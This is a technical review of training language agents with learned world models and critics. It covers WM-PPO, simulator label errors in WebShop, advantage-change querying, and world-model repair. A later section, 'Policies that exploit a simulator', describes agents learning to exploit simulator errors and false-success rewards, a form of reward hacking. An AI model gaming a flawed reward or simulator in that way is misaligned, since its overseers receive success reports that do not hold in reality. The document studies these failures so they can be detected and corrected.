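A full simulated run estimates $V^{\pi}(s')$ by playing on from $s'$ and returning a 1 or a 0. The critic estimates it directly, using what it learned from earlier episodes. Backgammon programs have long evaluated moves by the positions they lead to, but they can compute the next position from the rules, whereas WM-PPO has to predict it.

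The critic's estimate doesn't depend on the random outcome of a single run. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes about 133 runs per action, while the critic scores each action once. Stopping after one step also limits the effect of prediction errors. On ScienceWorld, the world model predicts about 85% of observations exactly, so if its errors were independent, only about 4% of 20-step simulated runs would be exact throughout.

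The drawback is that more computation no longer fixes a wrong label. Extra runs average out random variation, but if the critic scores a situation too high, it will do so in every run.

A good critic can still detect consequences that come much later. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air doesn't end the episode, but the agent can't move air into a box. Critics from three training runs assigned values of 0.03 to 0.34 to the situation after focusing on the air, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 after going to the hallway. When Gao and colleagues ran episodes to the end after each action, the agent succeeded in none of 24 after focusing on the air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

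The paper also compares WM-PPO with MC-PPO on small Sokoban puzzles. MC-PPO estimates the value of each situation from 1,000 long simulated runs of random moves. It solved 77.3% of the test puzzles after about 33 million runs, and WM-PPO solved 87.0%. Random moves rarely solve a puzzle that the trained policy could, so this isn't a clean test of critics against runs. Runs continued by the current policy would give more relevant values but take far more computation. Each method was also trained only once.

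### Three tests on ALFWorld

Before using the full method, Gao and colleagues tested the idea in stages on 274 games with a partly trained policy and its critic. They first varied how the agent chose among its four sampled actions.

| How the agent chooses | Success |
|---|---|
| Most common of the four actions | 56.9% |
| Critic's value, next observation predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
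| Critic's value, next observation predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value, real next situation | 70.4% |

For the last row, the researchers ran each candidate action for one step in a copy of the game. Most of the gain came from judging intermediate steps. A rule that chose an action if it finished the task immediately, and otherwise followed the majority, reached 59.5%.

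Predicted consequences preserved about 70% of the gain from real ones. Half of that came from the untrained language model, which can presumably predict some of the effects of everyday actions such as opening a fridge.

The next experiment tested whether the policy could learn from the comparisons. The policy played 500 new games and proposed at least two different actions at 8,042 decision points. One round of training on these labels, without any task rewards, raised the policy's success rate on its own from 57.1% to 65.3%, almost as high as when the world model and critic are consulted at every step.

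Training the same way but with the most common action as the label gave 56.9%, which is no improvement. Both runs used the same data and number of updates, and their labels agreed at 44% of the decision points, so the gain came from which actions the labels favored.

The world model had better data in these tests than it gets in the full WM-PPO method, where it learns only from actions that the agent takes in its real episodes. In the tests, about 44% of its training examples came from copies of the game in which the researchers tried actions that the agent had proposed but not chosen.

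### What the world model and the critic get wrong

The world model's predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% when an action revealed new objects. Such actions made up a fifth of all steps, and finding hidden objects is the main difficulty in ALFWorld. Li and colleagues cite a study in which world models reached about 99% accuracy on single steps in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A developer can't judge from an overall figure like that how accurate the predictions are while the agent is searching.

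A world model can learn only what a closed cabinet is likely to contain. In 81% of comparisons between an observation that contained the target object and one that didn't, the trained world model gave the first a higher probability. The untrained model did so in 62%. These predictions matter for choosing actions. Deleting newly revealed objects from the real observations lowered success from 70.4% to 59.1%.

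WM-PPO uses only one prediction per action, which can distort the estimated value of searching. Suppose a cabinet contains the mug with probability 0.3. The agent will succeed 80% of the time if the mug is there and 40% of the time if it isn't, so opening the cabinet has a value of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The most likely observation is a cabinet without a mug, so the critic gives this action a value of 0.4. An alternative with a value of 0.45 will therefore be labeled as better than opening the cabinet. Predicting a distribution of outcomes, as Pham and colleagues do for people's reactions, would avoid this mistake.

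The critic also makes errors. Gao and colleagues played each candidate action to the end three times and found 195 pairs of actions with different success rates. The critic ranked 57% of these pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% in the half with the smallest margins and 71% in the quarter with the largest. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other never did.

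These figures probably understate the critic's accuracy, because success rates measured over three runs are noisy. If the true rates in each pair were 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect critic would appear wrong on 37% of the pairs whose measured rates differ.

Still, small margins aren't very reliable, and the median margin was only 0.008. In one game, the agent had to heat an apple, and a trained critic valued going to the fridge at 1.051 and going to the microwave at 1.044. (The critic's output can exceed 1, unlike a probability.) A label based on that difference would train the agent to choose the fridge over the microwave when it needs to heat food.

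### From a label to a training signal

WM-PPO turns each label into an advantage for every one of the four sampled responses. Let $z_k$ be 1 if response $k$ names the preferred action and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{z}$ be the average over the four. The advantage is then

$$A_k = w\,(z_k - \bar{z})$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable such labels have been. If one response names the preferred action, $\bar{z}$ is 1/4. At full weight, that response gets +3/4 and the other three get −1/4 each. The advantages add up to zero, so training shifts probability from the other responses to the preferred one.

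In a ScienceWorld task, for example, the agent had to make orange paint and then focus on it. Its bowl contained red and yellow paint. Three of the four responses were to mix the bowl, and the fourth was to focus on orange paint, which didn't exist yet. The world model correctly predicted that mixing would produce orange paint and that the game would reject the focus command. The critic valued mixing 0.153 higher than focusing. Here $\bar{z}$ is 3/4, so at full weight the three mixing responses get +1/4 each and the focus response gets −3/4.

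When the agent actually tried both actions in this situation, it completed the task either way. The reason to prefer mixing first therefore came from the predicted step, not the final reward.

The predicted observations also included the game's progress score, which was 50 after mixing and 40 after the rejected command. The score isn't part of the reward, but it is part of the critic's input, which may make comparisons easier than in an environment without a score.

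This calculation is like GRPO's, but it uses only which action won and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A large margin affects the update only through the weight $w$. Training combines these advantages with the ordinary PPO advantages from the real episodes.

WM-PPO also trains the critic on these predictions. The average of the estimates for the four responses approximates the state value, so it serves as an extra target. If the estimates are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, training moves the critic's value for the current situation toward 0.5. The weight $w$ applies to this target too, and the critic still learns mainly from the results of real episodes.

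### Weighting labels by real branches

WM-PPO compares its labels with real branches to determine which labels to trust. In each training round, the agent plays one main episode for each of 64 tasks. It then returns to three random points in each episode by replaying the earlier actions, tries a different action at each point if it can find one, and plays to the end. These branches also count as ordinary training episodes, so no episodes are run only to check the labels. Replaying works only if the environment is deterministic or lets the developer save its state.

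Each branch that started with a different action gives a pair of real outcomes. The pair scores +1 if the action with the higher estimated value succeeded and the other failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both had the same result. WM-PPO sorts the pairs by margin into three bins. It sets the boundaries so that half of the current labels fall in the bin with the smallest margins, 30% in the middle bin and 20% in the bin with the largest.

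Let $n$ be the number of pairs in a bin over the last four rounds, and let $g$ be their average score, which Gao and colleagues call the gain. The weight for new labels in that bin is

$$w = \frac{n}{n+40} \times \frac{g}{0.05}$$

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. A bin with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight. The first factor reduces the weight when there is little evidence, and the second gives full weight once the reduced gain reaches 0.05.

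Suppose a bin has 120 pairs and a gain of 0.04. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{120}{160} \times \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

A label in this bin with one preferred response then gives advantages of +0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15.

However, a gain of about 0.04 is weak evidence. It could arise if 25 of the 120 pairs had different outcomes and the label was right in 15 of them. Labels chosen by coin toss would do at least that well about 21% of the time. The formula also raises negative weights to zero, so a useless bin gets a positive weight on average by chance. Averaging over more rounds would reduce this noise, but the older pairs would come from an earlier policy and critic.

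In the largest bin on ScienceWorld, 33% of pairs late in training had different outcomes, and the label was right in 84% of those. The gain is about 0.33 × (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.22, which is more than enough for full weight. In the two smaller bins, the labels were right only 55% and 58% of the time.

To test the weighting, Gao and colleagues repeated one ScienceWorld training run with fixed weights. The success rate was 54.9% with the calculated weights, 48.6% with full weight for the largest bin and none for the others, and 44.0% with full weight for every label. Plain PPO reached 40.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are larger than those between repeated runs of WM-PPO.

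Some errors go undetected because each weight is an average over a whole bin. At some ScienceWorld decision points, the agent proposed both valid commands and commands that the game would reject. Labels with full weight favored a valid command at 78% of these points, so about a fifth favored a command that would waste a step. A consistent mistake about one kind of action can stay in the training data if most labels in its bin are right.

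### Results on the two games

Every method started from the same policy, which succeeded 27.0% of the time on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld. The table shows the success rate of the policy alone after training.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% | 3 |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% | 3 |
| Labels from a learned action-value network | 84.4% | 46.1% | 3 |
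| Real branches but no labels | 78.5% | 40.8% | 3 |
| World model frozen at the start | 76.3% | 38.7% | 1 |
| PPO, similar number of real steps | 63.5% | 39.3% | 3 |
| PPO, more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% | 3 |
| Most common action as the label | 17.2% | 25.0% | 1 |

The second row is the right comparison for the three rows below it, since none of them uses the extra critic target. Removing the labels but keeping the branches lowers success by about 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld, so the gain doesn't come from the branches alone.

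Excluding replayed steps, WM-PPO took about as many real steps as the smaller PPO runs on ALFWorld and 13% more on ScienceWorld. With replayed steps included, it makes about as many environment calls as the larger PPO runs, so those runs' 83.1% and 43.8% are a fairer comparison if replaying takes as long as acting. The best competing PPO variants reached 87.2% on ALFWorld and 46.5% on ScienceWorld.

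The trained agents' behaviour differed in ways that fit the labels. In ALFWorld tasks that require heating, cooling or cleaning, the WM-PPO agent put the object away too early in 17% of the episodes in which it had picked it up, compared with 41% for the agent trained with the smaller PPO budget.

With longer training on ALFWorld, WM-PPO rose only to 88.7%, while the larger PPO runs reached 90.8% and the single run with a frozen world model reached 93.4%. On this game, WM-PPO learns from fewer steps but doesn't end up with a better policy.

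WM-PPO also needs 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round as the smaller PPO runs. Based on the reported averages, it used roughly 110 GPU-hours to reach 87.5% on ALFWorld, while the larger PPO runs reached 90.8% with roughly 100 GPU-hours. The method therefore makes most sense when real steps are slow or costly and computation is comparatively cheap.

### What each part contributes

The world model has to keep learning, at least on ScienceWorld. An updated model predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly throughout training, while a frozen model's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% as the policy reached new situations. Late in training, labels with large margins were right 88% to 93% of the time with the updated model and 53% to 64% of the time with the frozen one.

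The evidence is weaker that predicting the next observation is better than estimating action values directly. The action-value network takes the situation and a proposed response and outputs a number, without predicting an observation. Its large-margin labels on ScienceWorld were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the world model and critic. But the final success rates differ by only 1.1 points on ScienceWorld and 4.0 on ALFWorld, and results for the action-value network varied by 10 points or more between runs. The network also used just over half the GPU-hours of WM-PPO, so a developer should probably try it first.

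Much of the world model's advantage on ScienceWorld comes from predicting immediate endings. WM-PPO replaces the critic's estimate with 1 if the predicted observation shows that an action completes the task, or with 0 if it shows that the action ends the task in failure. Late in training, comparisons with one predicted ending were right 95% of the time. When both actions left the episode running, the comparison depended on the critic's estimates and was right 62% of the time. Without the extra critic target, this figure was 55%.

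ALFWorld's observations don't show episode endings, so every label depends on the critic. The large-margin labels there were correct only 60% to 66% of the time.

The critic may also not work well on new tasks. Gao and colleagues took decision points from 60 ScienceWorld test games, carried out the candidate actions and played each one to the end five times. Three trained critics ranked the real next situations correctly in 47% to 54% of the pairs with different results, and they did no better on the largest margins. Five runs give noisy success rates, which lowers the measured accuracy, but the accuracy is still close to chance. This doesn't affect the policy's test results, because the policy doesn't need the critic after training. A developer who wants to label other tasks with the critic should first check it against real branches from those tasks.

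### Two frozen world models for pedestrian navigation

A fixed scoring rule can replace the critic if a good outcome is easy to define. In *Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) train a simulated pedestrian to walk through crowds. The policy chooses among 100 paths, each 0.8 seconds long, taken from recordings of people. At each decision point in training, they compare ten candidates: the policy's five most probable paths and five random ones.

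Two world models predict what follows each path. One predicts where nearby people and vehicles will be and how fast they will be moving. The other predicts a map of the ground ahead, with labels such as sidewalk, road and building. The score of a path is

$$\text{progress} - \text{abruptness} - \text{current risk} - \text{predicted risk} + \text{ground}$$

where the last two terms come from the world models. GRPO then trains the policy on these scores.

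In five test scenarios, the trained agent reached its goal without a collision 77.4% of the time on average. Removing both world models lowered this average to 37.3%. It also fell to 47.7% when the candidates were only the ten most likely paths, and to 42.6% when they were ten random ones. The most likely paths are too similar to teach the policy much, and most random paths are obviously bad.

Hong and colleagues also tested an agent that runs both world models before every decision. It succeeded 80.6% of the time but took 1.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.065 seconds for the trained policy. A path lasts 0.8 seconds, so the slower agent couldn't keep up in real time. Training on the comparisons preserved nearly all the benefit.

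The scoring rule contains judgements that a critic would otherwise have to learn from outcomes. Clear sidewalk gets 6/34 for the ground term and clear road gets 1/34, a difference of about 0.15. Progress is the share of the remaining distance that the path covers, so if the goal is 5 meters away, a path on the road makes up the difference by ending 0.74 meters closer to the goal. That trade may or may not be acceptable, depending on the traffic, and no real outcome in the training procedure can correct the rule if it is wrong.

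The score also uses only a single prediction, so Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it misses slower effects, such as a person giving way several seconds later. A critic could estimate those effects, but it would need episodes with a clear final result.

Both world models were frozen before policy training, and their scores weren't checked against the real outcomes of the candidate paths, so group-relative training can push the policy toward paths that the models overrate. On held-out data, the predicted positions of other people and vehicles were off by 0.18 meters on average. If those data contain only paths that people chose, this figure may not apply to the five random candidates.

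### Testing a ranking with shuffled demonstrations

A ranking of candidate actions can look accurate for reasons unrelated to their predicted consequences. In *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) test for this with TabWM, a model that predicts how an action changes a database. For example, expediting one order may use up the remaining stock and delay another customer's order. TabWM has to infer the system's rules from demonstrations, which are records of earlier actions and the changes that followed.

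At 160 decision points, TabWM predicted the results of 64 sequences of three actions. The researchers ranked the sequences by predicted return, ran them all in the true simulator, and compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Regret is how far the top-ranked sequence falls short of the best one, as a share of the range between the best and the worst.

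| Source of the predictions | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| True rules of the system | 0.732 | 0.107 |
| TabWM, 64 demonstrations | 0.622 | 0.207 |
| TabWM, 64 shuffled demonstrations | 0.338 | 0.392 |
| No change predicted | 0.345 | 0.393 |

For the third row, the researchers paired each demonstrated action with the consequences of a different one. The model got the same amount of data but could no longer learn which action caused which change. Its ranking became no better than a ranking based on the assumption that nothing ever changes.

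That baseline reaches 0.345 because actions have known costs, and sequences with lower costs tend to have higher returns. Without the controls, a reader might credit the world model with the whole correlation of 0.622. Even the true rules reach only 0.732, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 1. TabWM covers about 70% of the distance between the baseline and that ceiling.

Better predictions didn't always lead to better choices. With 16 demonstrations instead of 64, the predictions were clearly less accurate, but regret was almost the same, at 0.208. A developer should therefore measure both how well a world model ranks actions and how often its predictions are exact.

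Zhang and Kasneci use the rankings to choose actions, not to train a policy, but the same control would work for preference labels. In a method like WM-PPO, the developer could swap the predicted observations between the candidate actions, rerun the critic and check the new labels against real branches. If the swapped labels are right as often as the original ones, the predicted observations aren't making the labels more accurate.

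## How simulator errors reach the trained model, and how to check for them

Simulated outcomes can be wrong because of noise, which varies from run to run, or bias, which is consistent across runs. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

### More runs can make a label worse

Take action A again, with a true success rate of 0.6, and action B, with 0.5. Suppose the simulator is right about A but gives B a success rate of 0.65, perhaps because it leaves out a step at which B often fails. The probability that a label from $K$ runs per action correctly favors A is then

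$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.60-0.65}{\sqrt{(0.24+0.2275)/K}}\right) \approx \Phi\left(-0.073\sqrt{K}\right)$$

| Runs per action | Correct labels, accurate simulator | Correct labels, biased simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 42% |
| 64 | 87% | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

With the biased simulator, more runs make the wrong label more certain. A significance test doesn't prevent this, because at 1,000 runs about 75% of these comparisons pass the test used earlier, and nearly all of them favor B.

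The label is wrong because the simulator overrates B by 0.15, which is more than the true margin of 0.1. As with simulated users, an equal error for both actions would cancel out.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, separate noise and bias in the same way. Their agents write programs for machine-learning competitions, and a language model predicts each program's score, which saves running it. They write the predicted score as

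$$\hat{r} = r + b + \xi$$

where $r$ is the true score, $b$ is the bias and $\xi$ is noise with a mean of zero. They then derive an upper limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Smaller training steps shrink the part of this limit that comes from noise, but neither smaller steps nor more training shrinks the part that comes from bias. The actual loss can be lower than the limit. For example, a bias that is the same for every attempt in a group disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

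The WMRL method executes about 10% of the groups and uses the results to correct the predicted scores for the rest. It fits a curve from predicted to true scores, and it gives the executed groups more weight when the corrected predictions are still inaccurate. On held-out competitions, a 9-billion-parameter agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 21.6 with WMRL, 18.8 with real execution throughout, 16.8 with a mix of executed and predicted scores without the corrections, and 16.1 with predicted scores alone. WMRL used 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 for real execution.

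The fitted curve never falls, so it can't repair a reversed preference. If the simulator scores B above A, B's corrected score is still at least as high as A's. The curve can produce a tie or change the gaps between scores, which affects GRPO because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With rewards of 0, 0.7 and 1, the middle attempt is 0.13 above the average. If the curve lowers 0.7 to 0.3, the same attempt is 0.13 below the new average.

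### False successes in a simulated shop

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, studied how simulator errors affect the training of a shopping agent. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The agent has to buy an item, and the purchase succeeds only if the item has all the requested attributes and options at an acceptable price. A world model can replace the shop by generating its pages and predicting whether the purchase succeeds. Mao and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on 16 tasks per update, with eight attempts at each, so the candidates are whole attempts at a task rather than single actions.

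They compared several ways of splitting training between the executable shop and the world model, then tested each agent on 200 tasks in the executable shop.

| Source of training experience | Success after 150 updates |
|---|---|
| Executable shop only | 63.5% |
| World model only | 56.5% |
| Random half of the groups in each | 61.0% |
| Executable for 75 updates, then world model | 58.5% |
| World model for 75 updates, then executable | 62.5% |
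| Executable for 30 updates, then a falling share | 64.5% |
| Executable for 30 updates, then a rising share | 67.0% |
| Executable for 30 updates, then a random half | 68.5% |

The best result came from mixing the two sources after a short period of real execution. But there was only one run of each schedule, and with 200 test tasks each figure has a standard error of more than three percentage points. The agent with the best final score had scored only 52.5% at update 120. Training in the executable shop alone reached 66.0% after 90 updates, by which point it had executed as many groups as the three best schedules did in 150 updates. These results support using some real execution, but they are weak evidence that a mixture is better than real execution alone.

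Wrong rewards lower the agent's success rate even when the simulated pages stay the same. Mao and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) for 30 updates, using simulated pages throughout. The success rate reached 60.0% with rewards from execution and 51.0% with rewards from the world model.

To count the errors, they took nine checkpoints from different training runs and sampled eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. They then replayed the recorded actions in the executable shop and compared the results with the simulated labels. The world model mislabelled 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts, depending on the checkpoint. Most errors were false successes, in which the world model labelled a purchase as successful but it failed when executed.

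When the agent trained only in the world model, false successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75. False failures, in which the simulator rejects a purchase that would have succeeded, rose only from 8 to 12. The agent may have learned to make purchases that the simulator wrongly accepts. But false successes would also increase somewhat if the agent completed more purchases, because an attempt without a purchase is unlikely to count as a success.

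Mao and colleagues also corrected one type of error at a time during training, in a random half of the groups. The final success rate was 60.5% when they corrected false successes, 52.5% when they corrected false failures and 45.0% when they corrected neither. Correcting both gave 55.0%. It should do at least as well as correcting false successes alone, so the 5.5-point shortfall suggests how much single runs can vary.

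The household game ALFWorld showed the opposite pattern, with 97 false failures and 45 false successes in 2,560 simulated attempts. A developer who looked only for false successes would have missed most of the errors there.

### How one wrong label changes a whole group

GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task, so one wrong label can change all eight advantages. Suppose the simulator marks four attempts as successes and four as failures. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The developer then executes the attempts and finds that one success is false. With three successes left, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which changes the advantages as follows:

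- The false success goes from +1 to −0.77.
- The three real successes go from +1 to +1.29.
- The four failures go from −1 to −0.77.

Mao and colleagues call the average size of these changes the advantage error. In this example, the error is (1.77 + 3 × 0.29 + 4 × 0.23)/8, or about 0.44. The example treats all attempts as equally long, but their calculation gives more weight to attempts with more actions.

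The same number of wrong labels can have different effects in other groups.

| Simulated labels | Result of execution | Advantage error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 successes, 4 failures | One success is false | 0.44 |
| 8 successes | One success is false | 0.66 |
| 1 success, 7 failures | The success is false | 0.66 |
| 8 successes | All eight are false | 0 |

In the last row, every attempt has an advantage of zero before and after the correction. GRPO therefore learns nothing about which attempt was better, but the errors don't push it in the wrong direction either. They may still mislead other learners. For example, a critic trained on these labels would learn that all eight attempts were good.

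Both extremes occurred in WebShop. In one task, the agent had to buy gray, medium women's shorts with particular features. The world model labeled all eight purchases successful, but all eight failed when executed, so correcting the labels left the advantages unchanged. In another task, the agent had to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood for less than $20. One attempt bought a children's protein shake that the simulated page listed at $100, and the world model labeled it successful. Correcting that one label moved the attempt's advantage from +0.24 to −1.64, and the group's advantage error was 0.82.

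In the shop, errors within a group rarely cancelled. Correcting the labels changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 groups with at least one wrong label. But in a separate set of generated tool environments, 139 of 144 groups had zero advantages under both a program and a language-model judge, even though the two disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 labels. The percentage of wrong labels can therefore be a poor measure of their effect on training.

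### Choosing which groups to execute

A developer who can afford to execute only some groups should pick those where a correction would change the advantages most. Mao and colleagues do this with a method called advantage-change querying:

1. A small classifier reads each simulated attempt and estimates the probability $p_i$ that its actions would succeed in the executable shop.
2. A program draws 128 possible sets of true labels from these probabilities.
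3. For each set, it recalculates the group's advantages and measures how far they move from the simulated ones.
4. The developer executes the four groups out of 16 with the largest average change.

With $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ as the $m$-th set of possible labels and $y^{\text{WM}}$ as the simulated ones, the score of a group of eight is

$$q(G) = \frac{1}{128 \times 8} \sum_{m=1}^{128} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left| A_i(\tilde{y}^{(m)}) - A_i(y^{\text{WM}}) \right|$$

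Ranking groups by expected advantage error can give a different order from ranking them by expected number of wrong labels. Suppose the simulator marks all eight attempts in one group as successes, but each has a 5% chance of being real. About 7.6 labels are probably wrong, but there is a 66% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case the advantages don't change. The expected advantage error is 0.23. A second group has four simulated successes and four failures, and the only doubtful label is a success with a 30% chance of being real. Its expected number of wrong labels is 0.7, but its expected advantage error is 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.31, so it is the better group to execute.

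When the developer executes a group, the program replays the recorded actions and replaces the labels, but keeps the simulated pages in the training data. This tests whether the actions work in the real shop, but doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had seen the real pages.

Mao and colleagues took an agent that had trained for 75 updates in the world model and trained it for 45 more, using different ways of choosing which groups to check. On the 200 test tasks, the agent reached 61.0% with advantage-change querying, 53.5% with random checks and 59.5% with checks of the most likely errors. On another 500 tasks, the figures were 62.0%, 55.0% and 58.2%.

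The 7.5-point gain over random checks probably overstates the benefit. With half as many checks, random selection reached 62.0% and advantage-change querying reached 59.5%. Random selection reached only 53.5% with the full number of checks, so that run may have been unlucky. Three repeated runs that began with an untrained agent give a steadier estimate, with advantage-change querying beating random checks by 2.5 points on the 200 tasks and 3.0 on the 500. In a comparison that Mao and colleagues had planned in advance, using WMRL as the training method, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

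The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate. It is a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and a version trained on 2,048 labels was right 74% of the time on held-out attempts. A neural predictor trained on the same labels was right 91% of the time, but it selected groups whose advantages changed less, and training with its selections led to lower success (56.0% compared with 58.5%). Collecting labels for a classifier requires real execution. The default set of 13,248 labels took up to 99,197 real actions, about three times as many as the checks in one full training run. A set of 1,024 took at most 7,686 and did just as well in the one run that tested it.

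### Policies that exploit a simulator

Training can increase a simulator's errors because it favors actions that the simulator overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* defines exploitation by comparing two policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected total in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

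$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that some pair of policies will be ranked in the wrong order by the simulator whenever the set of possible policies allows every small adjustment to a policy's probabilities, unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. But the proof doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the reversal is large enough to matter.

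A second result limits the size of the reversal. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to wrong next states after any action. The simulator can't favor one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while reality favors the other by more than $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

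The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 10 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 0.83, out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it has to be about 50 out of 100, so a one-percent error per step can allow large reversals over a long horizon. These figures assume the worst case, in which the errors consistently favor the wrong policy. Developers rarely know $\delta$ for a language model, so the formula is more useful as a reason to keep runs short than for choosing their exact length.

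*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots (2026)* rebuilt a learned simulator for a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data. The resulting simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but the recordings contained no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy trained by the simulator's original developers. Testing the simulators on more recordings of successful walking wouldn't have revealed the problem.

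The evaluator can also be faulty. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards (2026)*, a vision-language model judged whether a robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The model often reported success too early, and the robot's predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never completed the task.

A single error can also affect the rest of a simulated run. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience (2026)* describes a text game in which an agent tried to dance in a closet. The world model returned a message that dancing wasn't possible there but also awarded ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next.

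Simulated training sometimes works better than real training. Li and colleagues cite Simia-RL, in which a language model simulates office software and calculates the rewards. Agents trained this way did better on the OfficeBench test than agents trained in the real environment, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more consistent. Li and colleagues also describe a recurring problem in which a simulator's replies become less realistic as the agent reaches unfamiliar states. One remedy is to restrict what the simulator can output, for example to web pages that a browser can display.

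### Repairing a world model with preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a world model by asking people which of two imagined events is more realistic. Asking which is better could reinforce the model's errors. For example, if one imagined route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall, a person asked for the better route may choose the shorter one, but should reject it if asked which is more realistic.

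RENEW uses the answers to train the world model itself. Let $\ell(\tau)$ be the log-probability that the world model assigns to a sequence of events $\tau$, given the actions. The probability that a person finds $\tau_1$ more realistic than $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\ell(\tau_1)-\ell(\tau_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with log-probabilities as the scores. Training raises the probability of the realistic sequence relative to the unrealistic one.

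To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW trains three versions of the world model and selects more questions about situations where they disagree. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again and selects new questions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes of four sizes, with world models that had each learned from 500 recorded steps. The table shows how often the models predicted the next state correctly before and after training on 1,600 preference labels.

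| Maze | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A program that knew the correct next state gave all the answers, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with people. They also measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty but didn't include training a policy in the repaired model, which would directly test whether exploitation had decreased.

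A world model trained only on preferences, with no recorded steps to start from, needed around a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 real steps. Learning from preferences makes more sense for correcting obvious mistakes when real steps are dangerous or unavailable. On two control tasks with continuous positions and speeds, when each question compared two predictions, choosing questions at random gave lower errors than choosing those where the models disagreed.

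Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the versions share. If none of the recordings contains a fall, three models may all predict that the robot never falls. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning (2026)* suggests finding such errors another way, by training the simulator against a policy that searches for unrealistic events with a high reward. The developer still needs real data or an informed judge to decide which of the events it finds are unrealistic.

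### When preference training distorts probabilities

Even truthful comparisons can make a world model less accurate. Suppose a robot pushes a cube, which stops on the left in half of the pushes and on the right in the other half. It never stops in the middle, where there is a glass. After each real push, a judge sees two possible outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened.

When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left and "middle" wins if it went right, so each wins half the time. The same is true of "right" against "middle" and "left" against "right". The Bradley–Terry model fits these results by giving each outcome a probability of one third, even though "middle" never happens, and more comparisons won't change this.

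The error can reverse a preference label. If left and right are each worth 1 and hitting the glass is worth 0, the push has a true value of 1. The distorted world model gives it a value of 0.67, so a developer would wrongly prefer another action worth 0.8.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this effect with a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube past a protected object. Each push had one of 12 possible outcomes. The team found the true probabilities by running every push with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. Their language model was accurate at first. On new layouts, its predicted probability of a dangerous outcome was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

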